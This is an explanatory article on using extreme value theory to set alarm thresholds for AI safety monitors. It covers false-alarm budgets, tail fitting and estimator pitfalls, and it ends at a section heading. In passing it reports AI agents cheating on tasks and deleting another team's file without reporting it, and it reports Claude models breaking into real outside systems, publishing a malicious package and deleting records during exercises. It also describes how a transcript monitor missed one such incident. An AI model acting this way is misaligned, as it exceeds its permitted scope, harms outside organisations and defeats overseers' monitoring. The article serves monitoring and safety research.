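# Using extreme value theory to set alarms for AI failures that have never been observed

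## The problem of setting an alarm for a failure no one has seen

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of measurements, including values larger than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from perhaps a century of river gauge readings, and banks use it to estimate losses worse than any they have suffered. Machine learning researchers have adopted it to make similar estimates about AI failures so rare that no test has yet produced one.

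The natural place to use extreme value theory is in a monitor, a system that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system, gives each one a score, and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen alarm threshold. The score might be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a request concerns weapons, another language model's rating of how reckless an action looks, or a measure of how much a case differs from past traffic. Choosing the threshold is fairly easy when many failures have been observed, because one can look at their scores, but when none have been observed it has to be chosen some other way.

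### From scores to alarms

In practice, an operator sets the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless cases, called the calibration data, and picking a value that few of the scores exceed. The share of harmless cases that the operator is willing to see flagged is q, and the threshold that flags that share is z_q. With 10,000 calibration cases and a q of one in a hundred, the operator sorts the scores and puts z_q between the 100th and 101st highest.

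We can expect a threshold that worked on old cases to work on new ones if all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. This is the usual assumption, but the sorting recipe needs only a weaker one, that the cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling them all, calibration and future cases together, would not change their joint distribution. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. If cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, a new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with the n calibration cases, so it ranks above all of them with probability 1/(n + 1).

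With ten thousand calibration cases, the lowest false alarm rate this method can support is one in 10,001, unless it never raises an alarm. An operator who wants a rate of one in a million needs about a million harmless cases, or a way to extend the curve of scores past the highest one observed. Extreme value theory provides a way to do this, usually with a family of curves called the generalized Pareto distribution.

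Both assumptions fail under distribution shift, when future cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data. This can happen when users find a new use for a model, the developer ships a new version, or an attacker appears. A developer can narrow the gap between testing and use by collecting data from a small public trial, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a trial does not account for later changes.

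### Why counting runs out

Suppose now that a developer ignores scores altogether and just runs tests, n of them, independently, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with it, set that probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a million failures a day on a service that answers a billion daily queries.

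The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A developer who has seen 3,000 clean tests may have other good reasons to think it is, but the tests alone don't show it. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of clean tests, so lowering it from a million failures a day to one would take three billion of them, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic. Evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues, while deployed models process billions daily.

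*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model whose refusals hold up against nearly every prompt, with only one in a hundred million likely to get past them. A test on a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including even one such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. This difference in scale is enough for a failure that testing would probably miss to appear in use, even with no distribution shift and no attacker.

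The rule of three also applies to thresholds. If an operator sets the alarm at the highest of 3,000 harmless scores, the false alarm rate will average one in 3,001 over many repetitions. But in any single sample, there is a 5% chance that the highest score is low enough to make the true rate worse than one in a thousand.

Failures that happen often don't pose this problem, because they can be counted. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was still using, and filed no report. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's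 GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a 0.8% failure would appear at least once in about 375 independent runs with 95% probability. The estimates are still rough, and Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but they come from observed failures and don't require extrapolation.

### Keeping alarms within a budget, and forecasting the worst case

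People use the language of tails and thresholds for two jobs that have less in common than the shared mathematics suggests.

One job is to keep false alarms within a budget. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and somebody has to deal with each alarm. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a billion cases a day produces 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to review, the service needs about twenty reviewers. At one in ten thousand, it needs about two thousand. So operators have good reason to want very small values of q. This job is attractive because it requires only ordinary traffic, which operators have in abundance.

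The other job is to forecast how close the worst future input will bring the system to failure. Schwarzer and Niekum give each input a risk score that measures how near the system comes to failing on it. The developer can score only a small sample, the fit set, and wants to know the highest score in a much larger deployment set. Because that highest score depends partly on luck, they instead forecast a fixed quantity near it, the score that one input in n exceeds, where n is the number of inputs in deployment. This forecast needs no alarm, but the score must track closeness to failure. A measure of how unusual an input looks is enough for budgeting alarms, but useless here unless unusual inputs are also the ones on which the system nearly fails. Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given query makes the model produce the harmful behaviour, which one can measure even when every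 answer in the test was harmless.

A monitor can meet its target for false alarms and still miss almost every failure. Suppose a monitor ignores its input, draws a score uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.999999. Its false alarm rate is exactly one in a million on any traffic, with no calibration data and no assumptions about exchangeability, but it also misses an average of 999,999 in every million failures.

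A missed failure is a real failure that scores below the threshold z_q, so the number of misses depends on how failures score. Calibration on harmless cases doesn't show this, so the alarm also relies on an assumption that failures score higher than ordinary cases. Scoring higher on average isn't enough, because failures must score above z_q, which is far out in the tail when q is small. As an invented example, suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failure scores follow the same distribution shifted up to a mean of 3. Most people would call this a good monitor.

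| False alarm rate q | Threshold z_q | False alarms a day, on a billion cases | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 10,000,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 1,000,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 100,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1,000 | 4% |

Every threshold in the table gives exactly the intended false alarm rate, but an operator who can handle only 1,000 alarms a day still catches just one failure in twenty-five. Better extrapolation cannot improve this, because the thresholds contain no error to remove. Catching more failures with the same number of alarms requires a score that separates failures more widely from everything else.

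Estimating the share of failures that a monitor misses requires examples of those failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They still treat the resulting counts as lower bounds. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 30 known failures may still miss up to about 10% of failures of the same kind, and that figure doesn't cover other kinds. The method is sound for behaviour common enough to collect, but it can't be used for a failure no one has seen, because there are no examples to test the monitor on.

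### A failure that its testers did not foresee

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during what should have been exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this, according to Anthropic's first report on the matter, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

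In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. The earliest incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. The testing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds.

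The July review found six such runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. A tester who picked 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. A seventh turned up in August, in a set of transcripts that the July review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe, which makes the rate in that larger pool seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. Neither fraction means much as a failure rate, because the runs were far from independent. All seven took place in environments from the same partner, and four were runs of a single exercise that attacked the same company. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of the same type, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke it, which probably inflates the figure. Even so,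 the behaviour looks common within a very rare situation, and a count over all traffic doesn't separate how often the situation arises from how often the model fails in it.

The search also shows that an alarm's first threshold can be loose if reviewing what it flags is inexpensive. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. No team of people could read that many, so Anthropic had Claude review them.

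Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which reads that reasoning, treated the activity as permitted. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This is a missed failure in the strict sense, because the incident was real and serious but received low scores. A more exact threshold for harmless traffic would not have raised those scores.

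The classifiers that guard Anthropic's public models against misuse for hacking did far better, flagging more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts. But they also flag the opening instructions because those describe an offensive hacking exercise, and harmless exercises begin with similar instructions. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

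## How extreme value theory extrapolates a tail

Extreme value theory can place a threshold beyond the highest observed score because the far tails of very different distributions have nearly the same shape. Two numbers describe that shape, and an operator can estimate both from the highest scores in the calibration data.

### Two limit theorems

Let F(x) be the probability that a single harmless score is at most x, and let M_n be the highest of n independent scores. M_n is at most x only if all n scores are, which has probability F(x)^n. The operator doesn't know F and has to estimate it, and a small error in F at high scores becomes a large error in F(x)^n. A standard curve fitted to the bulk of the scores is therefore a poor basis for estimating the distribution of the maximum.

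The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem avoids the guess. The maximum climbs as n grows, so one first subtracts a number b_n and divides by a positive number a_n, much as the central limit theorem does with averages. If some choice of a_n and b_n makes the result settle into a limiting distribution that is more than a single point, then with a suitable choice the limit has the form

P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx > 0.

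Here ξ is the tail index, and at ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found the possible limits in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko worked out the conditions under which each one arises in 1943.

The exponential distribution is an example of how such a limit arises. If n independent scores each exceed x with probability e^(−x), we can set b_n = ln n and a_n = 1. Each score is below x + ln n with probability 1 − e^(−x)/n, so all n scores are below it with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows.

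The theorem is conditional, and some distributions have no limit of this kind. Nearly all the continuous distributions in textbooks have one, but the scores from a monitor that rates every case from 0 to 10, and gives a 10 to one harmless case in 500, do not. The maximum of a large sample of these scores is almost certainly 10, and no rescaling turns that single value into a continuous distribution. Extrapolation would be pointless here anyway, because the monitor can flag only all the tens or none of them, so it cannot achieve a false alarm rate between zero and one in 500.

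The second theorem concerns every score above a high initial threshold u, and the excess by which each one passes it. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published it in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975. For a suitable positive scale σ(u), as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution,

P(X − u > σ(u)·x | X > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ),

with e^(−x) on the right when ξ = 0. The limit is the generalized Pareto distribution. In practice one treats it as exact above some finite u, so that an excess is greater than y with probability (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

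The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem holds under the same condition as the theorem on maxima. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) state in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* that excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution if and only if rescaled maxima have a limit, and that ξ is the same in both. In practice, fitting maxima means dividing the record into blocks and keeping only the largest score from each, whereas peaks over threshold, the method based on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, keeps every score above u.

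*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) introduces the streaming algorithm SPOT, which assumes that a limit exists and that u is already high enough for the limit to be a good approximation. Assuming that a limit exists is much weaker than assuming a normal curve, but the paper goes too far in describing its approach as making no assumption on the distribution.

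In their basic form, both theorems also require independent draws from a single distribution. Other versions allow for clusters of high values, and hydrologists traditionally kept only the highest reading from each storm. An operator has the same problem when individual users produce bursts of high scores, since 200 scores above u may represent only 30 separate events.

### Heavy, exponential and bounded tails

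The sign of ξ divides distributions into three types.

| Tail index | What happens far out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | The tail thins like the power x^(−1/ξ) | Pareto, Student's t, Cauchy |
| ξ = 0 | The tail thins faster than any power | Exponential, gamma, normal, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | The tail ends at a finite upper limit | Uniform, beta |

*A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) gives the exact condition for each type. A tail is heavy with index ξ if, far enough out, multiplying the level by t multiplies the probability of exceeding it by t^(−1/ξ). With ξ = 0.5, for example, doubling the level cuts the probability to a quarter, however high the level already is. With an exponential tail (ξ = 0), each doubling cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. When ξ is negative, the probability follows the same kind of power law in the distance left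 to the upper limit. The ξ = 0 type is very broad and includes the lognormal distribution, whose tail looks heavy over any range one is likely to observe.

The index ξ depends on the scale of the score as well as on the cases. Suppose a classifier reports a probability p and, among harmless cases, p is uniformly distributed near its maximum of 1. If the operator records p itself, ξ is −1. If the operator records the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the tail is exponential and ξ is 0. If the operator records the odds, p/(1 − p), ξ is 1. All three scales rank the cases identically, so the correct threshold would flag the same cases on each. A threshold estimated from a finite sample can flag different cases depending on the scale.

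### The threshold formula

A score can exceed a high level z only if it first exceeds u. The probability of exceeding z is therefore the probability of exceeding u, times the probability that the excess is greater than z − u. If N_u of the n calibration scores lie above u, the first factor is about N_u/n, and the generalized Pareto distribution supplies the second:

P(X > z) ≈ (N_u/n)·(1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

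Set this equal to the target q. Dividing by N_u/n and raising both sides to the power −ξ gives 1 + ξ(z − u)/σ = (N_u/(nq))^ξ, and hence

z_q = u + (σ/ξ)·[(N_u/(nq))^ξ − 1].

As ξ approaches zero, (A^ξ − 1)/ξ approaches ln A for any positive A, so the formula becomes

z_q = u + σ·ln(N_u/(nq)).

The ratio N_u/(nq) is how many times rarer the target is than a score above u, so it measures how far the operator is extrapolating. Siffer and colleagues use the same formula and compare the task to building a dike, where the scores are wave heights and z_q is the height of the wall. Hydrologists call z_q a return level, the value exceeded on average once in 1/q cases. The actual number of exceedances varies, and Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, put the chance of at least one in such a period at roughly 63%.

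If 200 of n = 10,000 scores lie above u and q is one in a million, the ratio is 200/0.01 = 20,000. The table shows how far above u the threshold lies for this target and some easier ones, with σ = 1.

| False alarm rate q | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 31.2 |

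The sample is large enough to include scores as rare as those in the first two rows, and there the three tails differ by at most a factor of about two. At one in a million they differ by a factor of five. With ξ = −0.1, no score can be more than 10 above u, but with ξ = 0.2, the highest score expected in the sample is already just under 10 above u.

Underestimating ξ is easier to notice than overestimating it. If the operator assumes ξ = 0 and the truth is 0.2, the threshold at 9.9 gives 85 false alarms per million cases instead of the target of one. A service with 1,000 cases a day would then have a false alarm about every twelve days, when the operator expected one in nearly three years. If the operator assumes 0.2 and the truth is 0, the threshold at 31 gives less than one false alarm in a quadrillion cases. This mistake is hard to notice on the same service, because even a correct threshold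 would go years without a false alarm. Meanwhile, any failure that scores between 10 and 31 above u goes unflagged.

### How far off the threshold can be

The operator has to estimate ξ from the 200 excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. Drees and colleagues derive a large-sample standard error of (1 + ξ)/√N_u for this method. At ξ = 0.2 this is 1.2/14.1, or about 0.085, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.034 to 0.366. With σ fixed at 1, the threshold is about 12 above u at the lower end of that interval and about 100 above u at the upper end.

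Fixing σ slightly overstates the spread. A larger σ and a larger ξ can each partly explain the same large excesses, so when the estimate of ξ is too high, the estimate of σ is usually too low. Accounting for this with the covariances that Drees and colleagues give reduces the standard error of the threshold from about 17 to about 15. The threshold is about 31 above u, so the standard error is still about half that distance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many excesses.

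### Estimating the tail index

Hill's estimator is the simplest estimator of ξ. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the tail is an exact power law, those logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so their average estimates ξ. The standard error is ξ/√k. At ξ = 0.2 and k = 200, this is 0.014, a sixth of the standard error for maximum likelihood.

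The precision comes from assuming that ξ is positive and that the scores have a natural zero. If u is 5 in the worked example with ξ = 0.2, the tail is an exact power law. The formula usually used with Hill's estimator then sets the threshold at u·(N_u/(nq))^ξ, which is 36, or 31 above u, as before. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing about the cases, but it lowers the Hill estimate from 0.2 to about 0.076 and the threshold from 31 above u to 17 above u. River flow and financial loss have a natural zero, but it is much less clear that a classifier's log-odds do.

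Hill's estimator also gives a positive number for any tail, heavy or not, because every ratio is greater than one. A Hill plot, which shows the estimate for each k, therefore can't be used to test whether a tail is heavy. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) recommends plots of the moment estimator instead.

Pickands' estimator works for any ξ. It takes the scores ranked m, 2m and 4m from the top and compares the two gaps between them:

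ξ ≈ (1/ln 2)·ln[(X_(m) − X_(2m))/(X_(2m) − X_(4m))].

In an exponential tail, the level rises by the same amount each time the number of scores above it halves, so the two gaps between the three scores are equal and the estimate is 0. The upper gap is wider in a heavy tail and narrower in a bounded one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the estimate. The estimate is noisy because it depends on only three scores.

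The moment estimator starts from Hill's average, M₁, and adds a correction that uses M₂, the average of the squared logarithms:

ξ ≈ M₁ + 1 − ½·(1 − M₁²/M₂)^(−1).

In an exact power-law tail, M₂ is twice M₁², so the correction is zero and the result is Hill's estimate. In lighter tails the correction lowers the estimate and can make it negative. The corrected estimate is consistent for every ξ, but adding a constant to every score still changes it because it uses the scores' logarithms.

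Maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ under which the observed excesses y₁, y₂, … would have been most probable. That means maximising

−N_u·ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ ln(1 + ξy_i/σ).

The maximum likelihood estimates have no closed formula, but a technique from Scott Grimshaw reduces the search to one variable. Maximum likelihood handles either sign of ξ, is unaffected by shifts in the scores, and extends easily to more complicated models. Its standard theory holds only for ξ above −1/2. According to Belzile and Davison, estimates below −0.3 are rare in applications, so this limit seldom matters for rain or floods. It could well matter for a monitor that reports probabilities, because scores spread evenly near 1 give ξ = −1. Recording log-odds instead avoids the problem. In small samples, likelihood estimates of ξ tend to be too low, as do the thresholds extrapolated from them.

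### Where the tail begins

All of these methods require choosing u, or equivalently how many top scores to use. If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that the limit theorem doesn't describe, which biases the curve. If u is too high, few excesses remain and the estimate is noisy. For the estimates to converge on the truth as the sample grows, the number of excesses has to increase while their share of the sample shrinks. A fixed rule such as "use the top 2%" therefore can't be right at every sample size.

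A traditional way to choose the threshold u is the mean excess plot. It shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which scores above v exceed it. For a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for heavy tails, stays level for exponential ones and falls for bounded ones. At ξ = 0.2, raising the threshold by 1 raises the average excess by 0.25. Ghosh and Resnick (2010), in *When does the mean excess plot look linear?*, found that under some extra assumptions only this family produces a straight line. So one sets u at the point above which the plot becomes straight.

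The right-hand end of the plot matters most but is the least reliable, because each point there averages only a few scores. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) describes the plot as extremely sensitive to the very largest observations, and analysts commonly ignore the last five or ten points. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean for the plot to estimate, and Ghosh and Resnick proved that the plot then converges to a random curve.

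Analysts read a Hill plot in a similar way, looking for a range of k over which the estimate stays roughly constant. But the plot resembles a random walk, and neighbouring estimates share nearly all their data, so a flat stretch can arise by chance. A third kind of plot shows the likelihood estimate of ξ at each threshold. Analysts look for a flat stretch there too, and neighbouring estimates again share nearly all their data.

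In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) reviewed more than forty formal procedures meant to improve on judging by eye and concluded that none is entirely satisfactory. They tested most of them on 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm from summer rainfall in Padova between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen procedures built around the generalized Pareto distribution gave thresholds from 13.6 mm, with 663 excesses, to 53.1 mm, with 34. Their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, yet their estimates of the 100-year return level all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Twenty-one procedures based mostly on Hill's estimator gave return levels from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest of these can't be right, since summer rain in Padova exceeded 48 mm on about 45 days in the 139 years.

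The procedures in the first group hardly had to extrapolate, because a 100-year level lies inside a 139-year record, so the narrow range of their estimates is only limited reassurance. Two of the fits differ much more further out. The fit with the lowest threshold has ξ = 0.08 and puts the 100-year level at 110 mm, while the fit with a threshold of 37.9 mm has ξ = 0.24 and puts it at 125 mm. Calculating the scale of each fit and extending the curves to a 10,000-year level gives roughly 220 and 400 mm, even though both fits use the same data and the same family of curves. An operator with 10,000 scores and a target of one in a million is extrapolating about that far.

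The plots also fail to identify a clear threshold for Padova. The mean excess plot seems to steady only near 50 mm, but an automated version of the same method picks the lowest candidate threshold. The Hill plot looks stable over roughly the top 150 values, but at a ξ well above the likelihood estimates. Belzile and Davison doubt that a correct threshold exists, because in most data the bulk of the distribution passes gradually into the tail.

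Climatologists may need to fit models at hundreds of thousands of locations, too many to choose each threshold u by inspecting plots. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) gives the lack of an efficient, automatic way to choose u as the main reason climatologists often fit block maxima instead, although peaks over threshold makes better use of the data. A company that runs many monitors and recalibrates each one with every new model would face the same difficulty.

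### Why the intervals are lopsided

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the worked example that is 31 ± 30, which puts the threshold anywhere from 1 to 61 above u. The lower end can't be a level that harmless cases exceed only once in a million, because more than fifty of the 10,000 calibration scores would lie above it. Belzile and Davison call symmetric intervals for such quantities potentially "appallingly bad", because they can include impossible values and can contain the truth much less often than they should.

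A profile-likelihood interval avoids this by testing each candidate threshold z against the data. For each z, one finds the pair of ξ and σ that best fits the excesses while keeping z_q equal to z, then calculates how far that pair's log-likelihood falls below the overall maximum. The 95% interval contains every z for which this shortfall is less than 1.92.

The resulting range usually extends much further up than down. A low candidate requires a light tail, which makes the highest observed scores too improbable, so the fit quickly worsens. A high candidate requires a heavy tail, which puts most of its extra probability where no scores were observed, so the fit worsens more slowly. The threshold formula has the same asymmetry because ξ appears in an exponent. Lowering ξ from 0.2 to 0.034 lowers the threshold by 19, while raising ξ by the same amount raises the threshold by 69.

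Belzile and Davison studied extreme rainfall at the airport at Maiquetía, on the Venezuelan coast. They fitted an extreme value model to the 142 daily totals above 27 mm between 1961 and November 1999, then estimated the level that the wettest day in fifty years has an even chance of exceeding. The estimate was 148 mm, with a 95% interval of 109 to 247 mm, which extends further above the estimate than below it. A correction for small samples raised the limits to 120 and 261 mm.

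These intervals cover only the error in estimating ξ and σ. They assume that the generalized Pareto distribution holds exactly above u, and they usually leave out the uncertainty in choosing u.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems describe a limit, but neither gives the speed at which a particular distribution approaches it. For the normal distribution, the approach is very slow. Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to ten million simulated excesses over each of three thresholds, which 10%, 5% and 1% of values from a normal distribution exceed. The fitted values of ξ were −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088, while the limiting value is 0.

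For moderate extrapolation, the difference between the fitted ξ and its theoretical limit of 0 does little harm, and the fitted value is a better guide than the limit. On a standard normal distribution, the true one-in-a-million threshold is 4.75. A fit to the top 1% gives about 4.7. Setting ξ = 0 and taking σ from the average excess gives about 5.45, which a normal score exceeds only once in 40 million cases. Further out, the fitted curve fails too, because a negative ξ implies an upper bound, here about 6.5, and the normal distribution has none.

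A more detailed theory adds a parameter for how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape. One could in principle estimate that parameter and correct for the remaining bias, but Belzile and Davison report that such estimates are "typically far too noisy to be useful", since they depend on small departures from a curve that is itself hard to estimate.

Even with faster convergence, scores beyond the data may not continue the pattern of the scores within it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information in regions without data, so any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions. Extreme value theory makes a mild assumption, but the operator can't check whether it holds beyond the data.

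Suppose that one harmless case in 100,000 is of an unusual kind, such as a security lecturer's file of annotated attack code, and that these cases score about 50 above u. A calibration sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, and the other scores follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, with ξ = 0.2, every plot looks right and the formula puts the threshold 31 above u. The true false alarm rate at that threshold is 11 in a million instead of the intended one in a million. This is consistent with both theorems, because they describe what happens as u rises without limit, and at high enough values of u the unusual cases make up the tail.

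## Simulations in which the true tail is known

Nobody knows how much rain would fall in Padova on a once-in-10,000-years summer day, so an estimate of it can't be checked against the true value. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution, calculates the true probability of exceeding some level, and applies the estimation method to only a sample. Repeating this a thousand times with new samples shows how large the errors are and whether the method tends to estimate too high or too low. The results hold only for distributions like the ones the researcher chose, and a monitor's scores may not resemble any of them.

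Most of these simulations invert the threshold formula. They fix a level and estimate the probability p of exceeding it. For an alarm, the level is the threshold and p is the false alarm rate.

### The price of counting

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw n scores and calculate the share above the level. The number above it averages np, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Getting within 10% of the truth 95% of the time takes about 384/p scores. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at roughly 480/p, though its formula, a cautious upper bound, gives about 1,100/p with natural logarithms. On any of these figures, estimating a rate of one in a million takes hundreds of millions of scores or more.

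Knowing the family of the distribution makes tail probabilities far easier to estimate. If scores are exponential with mean m, the probability of exceeding x is p = e^(−x/m), and the average of n scores estimates m with a relative error of about 1/√n. A small relative error in m causes a relative error in p about ln(1/p) times as large. At one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so estimating p to within 10% requires estimating m to within 0.7%, which takes about 73,000 scores for 95% confidence. The number needed grows with the square of ln(1/p). Going from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore multiplies it by four, while estimating p by counting the scores above x would take a million times as many.

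Ahn and colleagues prove that samples of order ln²(1/p) also suffice for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and for a Pareto distribution. The same reasoning applies to the Pareto distribution because the logarithm of a Pareto score follows a shifted exponential distribution, though they found the result somewhat surprising for such a heavy tail.

All of this depends on using the right family of distributions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2. A normal distribution fitted to it puts the probability of exceeding 16.3 at about 4.2 in a million, and a generalized Pareto distribution puts it about 1,000 times higher. An exponential distribution with the same mean and variance, which is the ξ = 0 member of the generalized Pareto family, reproduces the gap by giving 0.43%. But it has no values below 8.6, whereas the normal distribution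 has 16% of its values there, so a histogram of a hundred scores would distinguish them. The example is a good warning against choosing a tail from a mean and a variance, but it is less relevant to peaks over threshold, which fits the tail to the highest scores.

### A fit that needs more data than counting

Ahn and colleagues then drew scores from a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 and a scale of 1, so the fitted family was correct and the fit didn't rely on a limit theorem. For each target probability, they increased the number of scores until 95% of the estimates from 1,000 repetitions were within 10% of the true value. For targets of about one in a million or higher, fitting took more scores than counting. They conclude that counting may be the most reliable choice for probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, where researchers often use extreme value theory.

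The trouble comes largely from how they estimated ξ. They used a version of Hill's estimator that automatically sets how many top scores to include, and took the scale from the sample mean. The true tail here is (1 + x/2)^(−2), which is an exact power law in x + 2 but not in x. Hill's estimator is sensitive to such shifts, so it is biased unless x is much larger than 2. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% requires estimating ξ to within about 1%. For that precision, the estimator can use little more than the top one or two scores in every 10,000, and it needs tens of thousands of such scores, so it needs hundreds of millions of draws in all. *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) reports the same weakness in simulations with other heavy-tailed distributions, where Hill's estimator often had a small squared error but a large bias.

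Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, cite a result of Richard Smith that the relative error of a tail probability fitted this way shrinks with the square root of the number of excesses, provided the threshold u rises fast enough. The standard large-sample formulas give the number of scores that each method needs for 10% accuracy with 95% confidence:

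| Target probability | Counting | Exponential, unknown mean | Generalized Pareto (ξ = 0.5), maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 380,000 | 18,000 | 68,000 |
| 1 in a million | 384 million | 73,000 | 430,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 384 billion | 165,000 | 1.1 million |

Maximum likelihood should therefore beat counting by a factor of nearly 900 at a probability of one in a million, on the same distribution that Ahn and colleagues used. Their result gives strong reason to avoid this kind of Hill estimator, but little reason to avoid extrapolation. Return levels based on Hill's estimator also climbed steadily for the Padova rainfall as Belzile and Davison included more of the data.

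In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they drew scores with a density proportional to (ln(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, whose tail approaches but never exactly follows a power law, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution above many thresholds. After more than a billion draws, the estimate of a probability near one in a million was still not within 10% of the true value. A billion draws contain about 1,000 scores that rare, so counting them would almost certainly have given an estimate within 10%.

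The estimates were off because this tail thins faster further out, as its density shows. It thins like x^(−1.46) around the top 1% of scores, like x^(−1.73) around one in a million, and like x^(−2) in the limit. A curve fitted to the top 1% is therefore too heavy further out, and more data would only make the fit of the wrong curve more precise. Maximum likelihood would have the same problem. Ahn and colleagues mention the experiment but don't publish detailed results, so it isn't clear how far outside 10% the estimates were.

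### When the order of magnitude is enough

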